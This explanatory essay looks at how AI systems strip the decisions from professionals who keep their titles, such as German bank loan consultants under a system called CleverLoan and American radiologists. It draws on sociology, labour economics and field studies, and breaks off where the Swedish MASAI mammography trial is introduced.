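# Expert Professions That Keep the Title but Lose the Decision to AI: Effects on Purpose, Status and Oversight

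## Professional authority, and what is lost when only the title remains

Members of a profession, such as medicine, law or auditing, hold a licence or a protected title, work from specialist knowledge, and have the power to decide certain questions on other people's behalf. Usually one person has all three. A licensed doctor, for example, also has the knowledge, makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make it possible to separate them. A bank, hospital or public agency can install software that scores loan applications, reads scans or sorts claimants, and still employ the person whose signature the law or the customer expects. The clearest example is the bank loan consultant, who kept the title but lost the power to grant loans.

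A role is ceremonial when the person holding it keeps the title and the formal duty to decide but rarely or never changes the outcome. Which roles have become ceremonial is a question of fact, and the answer varies by profession. It also depends on what one thinks professionals had in the first place, which sociologists were debating long before AI.

### What makes an occupation a profession

A licence is the most visible part of a profession but probably the least informative. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write a code of ethics, yet few people would rank either occupation with medicine. The sociologist Andrew Abbott used these two examples in *The System of Professions* (1988), in a passage that *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes, to argue that abstract knowledge matters more than licences or codes. An occupation that works from general principles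 can redefine its problems and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and with hyperactivity in children. Workers who know only a routine cannot defend their occupation in this way.

Eliot Freidson's 1970 books set the terms of the debate about doctors. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) explains that Freidson defined a profession as an occupation that has gained autonomy, meaning control over the content of its own work. An occupation gains autonomy in two stages. It first shows that its work is reliable and valuable, which it can do mostly alone, by founding schools, setting examinations and forming an association. Society then grants it autonomy in law, but only if the public believes, rightly or wrongly, that the occupation serves the public. American medicine reached this point around 1910, when the Flexner report exposed the gap between medical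 knowledge and medical practice, and organised medicine received something close to a monopoly in return for a promise of quality.

Doctors worked without much supervision and also controlled the work of others in their field, as *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* points out in discussing Freidson. Cab drivers and lighthouse keepers also work without much supervision, but only because nobody finds their work interesting enough to interfere with, and that kind of autonomy brings little power. Freidson's later book *Professionalism* (2001) compares professional control with two rival ways of organising work, markets controlled by consumers and bureaucracies controlled by managers. On that scheme, a decision system that managers buy and configure moves the work towards bureaucracy, regardless of who signs the result.

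Abbott used the term jurisdiction for a profession's recognised claim to handle a certain kind of problem. He defined it as "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in Carrigan, 2023, *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*) and thought that professions compete for it continually. The work has three parts: diagnosis (deciding what kind of case this is), treatment (deciding what to do about it), and inference (the reasoning that connects them when the connection is not obvious). Software can enter at any of these points. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, give the example of an accountant whose tool picks out suspicious transactions. The accountant can see which transactions the tool flagged, but not why it flagged them or which others it nearly flagged. The accountant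 still decides what to do about the list, but much of the diagnosis happened before it appeared.

Professions gave away parts of their work long before computers. British solicitors held a monopoly on conveyancing, the legal transfer of property, but by the twentieth century they had handed the work to managing clerks whom they supervised very loosely. Abbott regarded this as a normal strategy for a profession that has claimed more work than it can do. Librarians instead codified cataloguing, which then moved to a lower, clerical layer of the occupation, according to a review that shares the title of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*. Railway dispatchers fared worst because their knowledge applied only to railways, so their profession declined when the railways did.

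The nearest precedent for a professional who signs what an AI system produces is the solicitor who delegated conveyancing to clerks. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two situations differ. Solicitors chose to delegate, ranked above the clerks, and could in principle take the work back. A professional whose employer has installed an AI system may have had no say in that decision and may have no right to overrule the system.

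### Title, authority, responsibility, pay, status and purpose

Six things need separate names because a worker can lose one and keep the others. People who say a profession is "losing its authority" often don't distinguish between these losses.

| What a professional may keep or lose | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Title | The protected name, licence or job description |
| Decision authority | The power to settle a case, including the power to overrule what a machine proposes |
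| Legal responsibility | The duty to answer for the decision if it turns out to be wrong |
| Pay | Earnings from the post |
| Status | The esteem that colleagues, clients and the public give to the occupation, as distinct from its pay |
| Purpose | The worker's sense that the work matters and that their own part in it makes a difference |

Suppose a town's planning officer used to rule on building applications, and now receives each one with a recommendation from software. The officer's title and salary have not changed. But if accepting the recommendation takes one click and refusing it takes a written justification to a manager, the officer has in practice lost most of the authority to decide, while keeping all of it on paper. The officer may still have to answer for a bad permit. The townspeople, who know nothing about the software, may respect the officer as much as before, but colleagues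 may not. Responsibility without authority is surely the worst of these combinations for the worker, though it can suit the employer well, since there is still a named person to blame.

American doctors lost autonomy between 1970 and 1986 while their pay rose, so their earnings would not have revealed the loss. Insurers, review boards and government payment rules all placed new limits on how doctors practised. Over the same years, doctors' average income rose from $41,800 to $119,500, which Wolinsky notes was a gain even after inflation.

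Purpose is closely related to professional role identity, which is how workers answer the questions "who am I, and what do I do?" as members of an occupation. Professionals form this identity by mastering particular tasks, usually over a long apprenticeship. Workers can experience disruption to it even on full pay, and Faulconbridge and colleagues expect the disruption to be acute where software can automate or imitate those tasks.

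### Earlier predictions of decline

In the 1960s many sociologists expected almost every occupation to become a profession. Marie Haug proposed the opposite in 1973 and called it deprofessionalisation. *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* (Haug, 1988) reviews the evidence from medicine against three marks of a profession: a monopoly of specialist knowledge, autonomy at work, and authority over clients. Authority over patients had clearly weakened, most of all among the young and the well educated. Autonomy was under pressure from payment rules that set how long a hospital stay the government would pay for, and from outside bodies that reviewed doctors' decisions. On knowledge, Haug named computers as the greatest threat and predicted that the issue would become who knew how to get the answer out of the machine. Haug thought the evidence favoured the hypothesis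 but did not confirm it, and suggested looking again in about 2009.

Most of the erosion of professional authority that Haug recorded came from payers, regulators and better-informed patients. Some of that authority was already being lost, which complicates any later claim that AI took it away.

Freidson rejected the argument about computers. In a reply that Wolinsky quotes at length, he argued that members of the profession decide what goes into the computer and how, and that only they are equipped to interpret what comes out. He also argued that new knowledge replaces whatever reaches the public, so the gap between expert and layman remains. He added that the profession as a whole can keep its position while ordinary practitioners lose ground to colleagues above them, a distinction that still holds.

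The first half of the reply fits today's systems less well than it fitted the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored rules that a human expert had spelled out. Richard Susskind helped to build one in 1988, the Latent Damage System, which told users whether a particular British statute applied to them and when their time to sue had run out. It contained the knowledge of one leading lawyer, Phillip Capper, and could not have existed without him. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) recall that they then thought a machine could never beat a great chess player, because no such player could explain how he played. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any such explanation, by examining up to 330 million moves a second. Susskind and Susskind use the term "AI Fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying the way the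 expert thinks. In systems that learn from data, no member of the profession writes the rules, and often nobody can say what they are, so Freidson's gatekeepers have much less knowledge to control.

The Susskinds describe a "grand bargain" in which society gives professionals exclusive rights over certain services and trusts them in return to look after the knowledge. They see two futures for it. In one, technology makes traditional professionals more efficient. In the other, the work is done by machines or by people who look nothing like lawyers and doctors. They expect both to run side by side for some time and the second to dominate in the long run. This replacement happens through decomposition, which means breaking a professional's work into tasks. Many of those tasks prove to be routine, and cheaper staff or a machine can do them.

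They support this with several hundred cases, such as J. P. Morgan's program for scanning commercial loan agreements, which reportedly saves lawyers about 360,000 hours of reading a year. Such cases show that machines can do professional tasks, but they provide little evidence about who makes the final decision afterwards. Haug and the Susskinds also both assume that a title loses its value once people can get the knowledge elsewhere, so a title that survives without the authority it once carried needs another explanation.

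### Why an organisation keeps the post

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because laws, courts, customers and public opinion expect them to. An organisation with the expected parts gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not those parts do anything useful. Licensed professions are among their main examples. Giving certain work to a certain occupation is "socially expected and often legally obligatory", apart from any calculation of efficiency. In their account, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedure, and whether the treatment works is less important.

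Keeping up such a structure often means following an expected procedure that is inefficient. Organisations deal with this conflict through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in which they keep the formal structure, let the actual work go on separately, and avoid looking too closely at the gap between the two. Hospitals avoid data on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspections still take place but are ceremonial, because a thorough one would expose the gap.

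Technology is on Meyer and Rowan's list too. An organisation that uses an approved technique looks modern and responsible, and is harder to accuse of negligence. So an employer may gain legitimacy by buying the AI system and gain it separately by keeping the human who signs, without ever settling what one adds to the other. The planning officer's town gets credit for both its up-to-date software and its qualified officer.

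People can maintain these arrangements in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that people's confidence in them is not fraudulent, and that staff who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A signatory in a largely ceremonial post may well prevent the occasional disaster.

The theory also suggests that ceremonial roles should last longest where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Where they can, Meyer and Rowan argue, efficiency tends to decide which organizations survive. *Metrics and comparison in a generative AI-infused university* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Abbott's related point that a profession loses control when its results are so easy to measure that outsiders can evaluate it. A professional is therefore in a weak position if anyone can score their decisions against a machine's, but may keep the post for a long time if those decisions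 are hard to grade. This is only a prediction. Meyer and Rowan's 1977 article argues from illustrations, mostly schools, hospitals and public agencies, and tests none of its propositions.

### Pay: which tasks the machine takes

Legitimacy may explain why a post survives, but it does not determine what it pays. The economists Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on which part of a job it removes. In their model, a job combines tasks that need different levels of expertise, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. Expertise raises pay because it limits how many people can do the job. When machines take the expert tasks, more people qualify for the easier work that is left, so pay falls and employment rises. Automating the simple tasks has the opposite effect, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains.

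Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks did less basic bookkeeping and were left with solving problems and making decisions. For inventory clerks, the tasks computers took over were the ones that had used their expertise, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and the remaining work was counting, stocking and weighing.

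| Occupation (United States) | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 | Average real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their number almost tripled.

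Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They used the vocabulary of the descriptions to estimate how expert each task was, assuming that expert work needs words that are rare in ordinary use and belong to a recognisable field. This measure predicts wages. Occupations that lose more tasks than they gain tend to shrink, whether the tasks were expert or simple. Autor and Thompson also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work. Their data end in 2018, before language models could draft a contract.

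Licensing makes the model harder to apply to the professions. In the model, the expertise that the remaining tasks demand keeps newcomers out, but a licensing law can keep them out even after those tasks demand less expertise. Thousands of people may be able to do the planning officer's remaining work but not be allowed to, in which case pay could hold up for as long as the legislature keeps the law in place. This is an extension of the model, not one of its findings, but it would explain how a professional could lose the decision and keep the salary.

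### Purpose: what the worker gets from the job

Psychologists have a formula for part of the remaining loss. In the 1970s J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that work motivates people when three conditions hold together. As Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, summarise them, workers must find the task meaningful, feel personally responsible for the outcome, and learn how it turned out. Hackman and Oldham traced these conditions to five features of a job, each of which workers rate from 1 to 7:

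Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Skill variety is the range of abilities a job uses. Task identity is how far the worker completes a whole piece of work, and task significance is how much that work affects other people. These three make the work meaningful, so the formula averages them. Autonomy gives the worker a sense of responsibility, and feedback provides knowledge of the results.

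Before automation, the invented planning officer might score 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5, in the order of the formula. The officer visits sites, hears objections, decides, and later sees the building go up. After automation, the scores might be 3, 3, 6, 2 and 3. Significance stays at 6 because the permits matter to the town as much as before, but the officer now handles only part of each case and seldom decides it.

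Before: (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 × 6 × 5 = 180

After: (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 × 2 × 3 = 24

The score falls by 87%. Most of the fall comes from the loss of autonomy, since cutting it from 6 to 2 would by itself reduce the score from 180 to 60. Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, it implies that a job with almost none motivates hardly anyone, however varied or important the job is. That is a strong claim, and later tests did not support it. They found that adding the five scores predicts workers' responses about as well. The officer's sum falls by 41%, from 29 to 17. The job has become worse by either method, but the gap between 41% and 87% is a good reason not to take either figure literally.

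Ranjit and colleagues set out to measure whether AI is really more likely to affect the satisfying parts of work. They recruited 202 American workers through an online survey platform to rate familiar tasks, 171 in total from 22 occupations. The workers rated each task on 33 statements, including ones about its value, its pointlessness and the freedom it allowed. The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. Finally, they compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that a patent-based index marks as likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that it marks as unlikely to be.

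The tasks more exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. This runs against the common expectation that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. The researchers warn that "mass demoralization" is a more central risk than mass unemployment.

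The finding deserves some caution. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale, while the study treats a gap of 0.1 between the two groups of tasks as large enough to report. Workers disagreed with one another almost as much, and random errors cancel out over thousands of tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that the model's ratings were too uniform and too positive in some sectors. When they repeated the comparison with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up and only the one for creativity did not, so the result for happiness and freedom is better supported. "Exposed" also means only that AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up considerably. A worker who uses AI for a first draft and then rewrites it freely keeps full authority over the task, even though it counts as exposed.

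### What happens to the checking

Employers and lawmakers usually justify keeping a human in the role as a check on the machine. The simplest measure of that check is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that the reviewer changes. A rate close to zero could mean that the reviewer's role is ceremonial, or that the machine is excellent and the reviewer is careful. Telling these apart requires testing the reviewer on outputs that include known errors.

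Automation bias and deskilling can weaken a reviewer's check on a machine even when the reviewer has full power to overrule it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, in a person or an occupation, because a machine now does the task. Automation bias can set in within an afternoon. Deskilling may take years and is harder to reverse, because an occupation that stops practising a skill also stops teaching it to newcomers. Both can affect post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from the original. The translator can change any sentence but must first notice that it is wrong, an ability that came from years of translating without the machine.

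## Bank loan consultants

In 2017 a large German banking group transferred decisions on small consumer loans from its loan consultants to a machine-learning system. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied the change from inside the bank, using the pseudonyms Main Finance for the bank and CleverLoan for the system. Main Finance has about 135,000 employees and more than 9,000 branches. CleverLoan handles loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured ones for cars, holidays and home improvements.

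The same software supplier's earlier tool only made recommendations, which consultants could follow, change or ignore. The 2017 version removed that choice. Main Finance was losing customers to online banks that approved loans in days rather than weeks, and its small-loan business was becoming less profitable. Managers blamed the high default rate on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. The bank also had too few qualified loan consultants and too many service-desk staff, whom it did not want to dismiss. If the system made the decisions, the service-desk staff could fill the consultants' posts.

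CleverLoan combines an applicant's age, marital status, income, address and assets with data from outside sources such as the German credit bureau SCHUFA, and returns a yes or no with the interest rate and terms. It also revises its criteria based on who repays. After the refugee crisis of 2015, for example, it identified length of stay in Germany as a predictor of default and began to refuse anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve that criterion. Only a few people at the supplier know the rules, and nobody at Main Finance does, including the managers. The consultants' authority therefore passed to the software and those few people at the supplier. Freidson had expected members of a profession to decide what goes into the computer, but neither the consultants nor their employer decides this at Main Finance.

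### The same loan before and after

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant, Sarah, who has known him for years. Under the old process, Tim explains his situation and Sarah decides in principle to lend. Two weeks later, she sees from his documents that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because of their relationship, and sets the terms herself. Another department verifies the paperwork, Tim signs the following week, and the money arrives five days later.

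Under the new process, Sarah types Tim's details into fixed fields during the first meeting and clicks a button. Within minutes, the screen shows a rejection and a guideline for explaining it. Tim's debts are too high, so she advises him to apply again when he has paid them off. He offers to pay a higher interest rate, but she has no way to accept. If the system had approved the loan, he would have had the money that day.

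Under the old process, Sarah lent to a risky customer because she knew him, the kind of decision that management blamed for the defaults. But she could also set terms to suit a customer's circumstances, which she can no longer do. She keeps her title and still has to explain the result, but the new process does not allow her to override it. Nobody inside the bank pretends that she decides, so her role is ceremonial mainly towards customers, who still make an appointment with a loan consultant and may assume that she has some say.

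### Experienced consultants lost what newcomers gained

In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the supplier. The consultants' reactions depended mainly on whether they had worked in lending before CleverLoan.

Consultants who had once made loan decisions themselves remembered the job as having some standing in the community. One compared it to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Others had seen themselves as problem solvers who made customers' dreams come true. Now they described themselves as data-entry assistants. One said that anyone could do the work and that losing the power to decide had not been good for their self-esteem. They also felt less respected inside the bank, where, according to one, the board now valued IT consultants more highly. Fiedler, quoted in the University of Passau's *When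 artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants*, called the potential to have influence one of the most fundamental human needs and warned that such AI systems can take it away.

Most of the newcomers had come from the service desk or reception, where they had greeted customers and filled in transfer forms. Under the old rules they could not have become loan consultants. After a short training course they had the same job description and tasks as colleagues with years of specialist training, and they liked it. One former service employee was relieved that the system made the decision, because that meant "you can't actually make mistakes".

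The two groups did the same work but described it in opposite ways, because the newcomers compared it with the service desk and the experienced consultants compared it with the job they used to have. The newcomers' arrival was part of the experienced consultants' loss, since a post that had once required a certificate and long experience no longer set anyone apart.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews other cases in which AI helped less skilled workers most. In one case, AI-written scripts raised the number of calls that customer-support staff resolved per hour by 14%, with larger gains for the less skilled. Those workers became better at a job they already had. The bank's newcomers are more like Uber drivers who rely on GPS, another example in the review, because technology let both groups enter an occupation without the knowledge it used to require.

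Autor and Thompson's model would predict lower pay in a job that has lost its expert tasks. However, German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. Strich and colleagues give no pay figures, so their study can show that the consultants lost status and purpose, but not whether their pay also fell.

### How each group coped

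Experienced consultants put more effort into the parts of the job that CleverLoan had not taken over. The system alerted them when a customer missed a payment or applied for a loan at another bank, and some used these alerts to call the customer and offer to combine the debts into one new loan. They also sold more pensions, savings plans and other products, and deliberately gave the loan less emphasis. This work was useful to the bank, but it was closer to selling than to judging whether someone could repay.

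Some consultants falsified the data. One explained that if the system refused a loan to a customer who had lived in Germany for one year, changing the entry to two years might get it approved, because CleverLoan did not necessarily check. The supplier has software that detects such patterns. The supplier's former chief executive said that the company usually ignored a single consultant but responded to a cluster in one branch, and that Main Finance would bear any losses.

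These false entries are the only overrides left in the process. A consultant might make one to help a deserving applicant excluded by a crude rule or, as one consultant described, just because the customer seems nice, and the bank cannot tell which. A false entry also hides the consultant's disagreement and, if the system learns from past entries, gives it bad data. An official override with a written reason would at least show where experienced staff think the system is wrong.

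Experienced consultants also insisted they were better than the newcomers. One said the new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline because they knew only the predefined path. The interviews cannot establish whether that is true.

Newcomers had more to prove than experienced consultants. They pointed to the system when a customer objected to a rejection, and ended the discussion. They read out its illustrated guidelines, which helped them sound competent, and when they did not understand something, they asked the supplier's staff by live chat so that their colleagues would not find out. Even so, one newcomer admitted being unable to explain convincingly why the bank would not lend.

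Strich and colleagues warn that errors in the system may go undetected because unskilled staff do not know enough to question a decision. Experienced consultants can recognise a bad decision, although they cannot reverse it. Unless the bank trains newcomers in credit assessment, fewer people at the branches will be able to notice mistakes as the older consultants retire.

### Hiding the machine's reasons

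Mayer continued to visit what appears to be the same bank until January 2025. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) examines how experts keep their authority over clients after losing the decision. Authority here means the expectation that clients will accept what the expert tells them, which an expert can have without the power to decide the case. The paper draws on interviews and conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers, and on about 31 days of observation.

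When CleverLoan rejects an application, it lists the reasons in a page of bullet points. Consultants often found these baffling. One could not understand why the system had refused someone with an above-average income and no debts, or what "unstable financial situation" meant. Many consultants turned the screen away from the customer and gave their own explanation, which Mayer and colleagues call masking.

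Consultants invented some of these explanations. If the page gave low income as the reason but the consultant thought the income was fine, the consultant might instead tell the customer that the problem was a bad credit history or a new threshold caused by inflation. One consultant said customers had no way of knowing otherwise. In a meeting Mayer observed, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history, and the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer did not know about.

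Consultants did this because they were afraid of becoming unnecessary. If customers learned that the job consisted of typing in data, they might apply online instead. Masking meant that customers still regarded the consultants as the experts, at a time when the consultants felt their standing inside the bank falling. But it also deprived customers of useful information. A customer given a false reason may go looking for a credit entry that does not exist and miss a wrong income figure that could have been corrected. European law on automated credit decisions, examined in a later section, is partly meant to prevent this.

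Masking didn't convince many customers either. They rarely argued, since they assumed the consultant knew best, but some planned to try another bank. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times in several years, so consultants seldom learned that their explanations had failed and kept giving them. On the last field visit, in 2025, a manager worried that customers would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers if the technology seemed to do everything.

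The two studies' findings do not fully match. In 2019 some newcomers were happy to show customers the system's rejection because it spared them an argument. Mayer and colleagues treat the consultants as one group and do not say whether former service-desk staff later started masking too.

### Why some experts rebuilt their authority

Mayer and colleagues compare the consultants with seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm, who also had to explain decisions they no longer made. Neither group regained the power to decide, but both ended up with more influence over their clients than the loan consultants had over theirs.

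| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Bank customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Did clients see their expertise as special? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Contact with clients | Usually one meeting | Continuous | Continuous |
| First response to the AI | Hid its reasons | Hid its reasons | Displayed its scores |
| Later response | No change | Learned to interpret its images | Redesigned its reports |

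The seed sorters used to judge quality by eye and by hand, often after decades of practice. From 2017 the company invested in machines that combine X-ray and other images with machine learning and sort each seed immediately, so nobody can step in. The sorters were left to load the seeds, switch the machines on and off and clean the floor. They too began by masking, telling managers that the machine had rejected a batch because of its colour when they had no idea why. The managers complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country to send each batch to.

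So the sorters studied the machine and developed a new expertise to replace the one they had lost. They noticed recurring features in the images and ran small research projects to find out how those features related to growth in the field. Eventually they could show a manager which part of an image suggested that some seeds would sprout late. The sorters and managers began to meet weekly, the sorters gave training sessions, and managers called them when a buyer complained.

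Senior managers had never much respected the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters welcomed an AI tool that chose candidates by personality scores. They presented the scores on their slides as objective. The managers were impressed at first but soon had questions, and one asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with strong and weak employees and suggested interview questions. Managers began to use these questions in interviews. But they could not see the recruiters' part in the report, and Mayer and colleagues suspect that this could weaken the recruiters in the long run. If the tool can "speak for itself", as one recruiter hoped, the company may have a reason to do without recruiters.

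Mayer and colleagues argue that experts tend to hide the machine when clients respect them and display it when clients doubt them, and that whether either group improves on its first attempt depends on regular contact with clients who complain. This is plausible and suggests that the consultants' problem lay partly in how the bank organised their work. But three workplaces are few for a theory with two conditions, and none combined doubting clients with rare contact. The groups also differed in other ways. Seed sorters could eventually check their explanations against plants in a field, while a loan consultant never finds out whether a rejected customer would have repaid. The study measures whether clients accepted the explanations, not whether the explanations were correct.

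### What a human adviser adds

Main Finance's manager feared that customers would see no point in a human adviser if a machine did the work. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested a similar idea at one of Germany's largest savings banks, though with investment advice rather than loan decisions. The experiment separated whether a human adviser improves the advice from whether one makes customers more willing to follow it.

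Researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans as possible investments, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk rating, and had the final say on what to recommend. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, but were not measurably more or less accurate than the AI's alone, although a test with 27 bankers and 24 loans could easily miss a small difference.

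In the second stage, 137 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first without advice and then with it. The analysis includes 130 of them. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from a banker working with an AI. Each group received seven correct recommendations out of ten. Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. Some of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, the gap was still about 11 points (79% of decisions followed the advice with a banker involved and 68% without).

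Customers benefited from the extra trust in this case. Yang and colleagues estimate that those with a banker involved earned about 45% more. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, so the direction is more certain than the size. Most of the gain came from riskier loans, where customers were presumably least sure of themselves. If the advice had been bad, the same trust would have cost them money.

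An online experiment with 87 participants helped explain the result. This time everyone saw the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it about seven percentage points more often when a banker had taken part, even though they had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time. Emotional trust, or how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser, seemed to matter, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

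A bank could therefore have a good commercial reason to keep a human adviser who does not make its decisions more accurate. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep certain posts because outsiders expect them, and here the benefit comes from how customers behave. It is less clear whether Main Finance would benefit in the same way. The bankers in the experiment had the final say and used it, while CleverLoan's consultants have no say in the decision, and nobody has tested whether customers would trust an adviser they knew to be powerless.

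The experiment also casts some doubt on the need for masking. The researchers gave a third group of customers the same advice as the banker-and-AI group but told them only about the banker, and these customers did not follow it significantly more often. Hiding the AI therefore gained the banker little, at least for investment advice, so the loan consultants may have been inventing reasons in order to avoid a loss of trust that disclosing the AI would not have caused.

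### Defaults, and the limits of one case

Main Finance reported that defaults fell and profits rose after it introduced CleverLoan. Strich and colleagues repeat this without giving figures or a comparison group. The report alone does not show that CleverLoan assessed applicants better than the consultants had, because a bank can lower its default rate by refusing more people, and the economy may have changed over the same period.

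Better evidence comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human or algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans had a 6.8% lower default rate and earned 10.2% more profit. Humans did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. This makes Main Finance's claim more believable. It also counts against the common argument that human judgement is most valuable in difficult cases, at least when the measure is repayment and profit rather than fairness to the applicant.

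The interviews at Main Finance are good evidence that these reactions exist and of what lies behind them, but they cannot show how common the reactions are among loan consultants in general, or whether they fade. Strich and colleagues interviewed people only once, two years after the change, so the experienced consultants were describing their former status from memory and may have remembered it as slightly better than it was. The paper does not report how many of the 39 belonged to each group. Its most dramatic passage, in which a consultant who once decided on a million euros asks what the sense of being there is, comes from the supplier's former chief executive, describing how consultants felt.

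Main Finance also went unusually far. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, found that German lenders mostly use fixed rules rather than systems that learn. A traffic-light model approves the green cases, rejects the red ones and sends the yellow ones to risk analysts, who examine the finances and decide. Front-desk staff have no authority over clear cases, so their position resembles Sarah's, but they can take an unusual case to a colleague who has some authority. One adviser had not expected the bank to be able to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, but a caseworker understood their situation and said to process the application by hand.

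## Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts for radiologists, and a fifth of those had been open for more than 60 days.

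Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had been about image analysis alone, and that radiologists would work with AI in future. The forecast was closer to the truth on image analysis. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that some tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early that year were for radiology. However, hospitals do not necessarily use the devices that the FDA clears. Only about 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school.

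### Why demand held up

Americans are having more scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else. Emergency doctors also order scans to save the time a full examination takes and to protect themselves against lawsuits. AI has probably increased the number of scans by making imaging faster and cheaper.

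Most AI tools do one narrow task, such as finding lung nodules, and they often work poorly together. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a single chest CT. One tool writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and another needs a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, points out that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to identify the false detections. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and describes himself as an AI optimist, told Issue Number One: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." The loan consultants at Main Finance had the opposite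 experience.

Payment rules and liability also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read. It is unclear who would answer for a missed diagnosis if no physician had read the scan. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some cases, carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that automating one task leaves more time for the others.

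Finding out who decides what a scan shows requires evidence from places where radiologists work with AI. Pay and demand are not enough to go on, because doctors' pay can rise while their autonomy shrinks, and the payment rule would sustain demand for physicians even if they never changed a result.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

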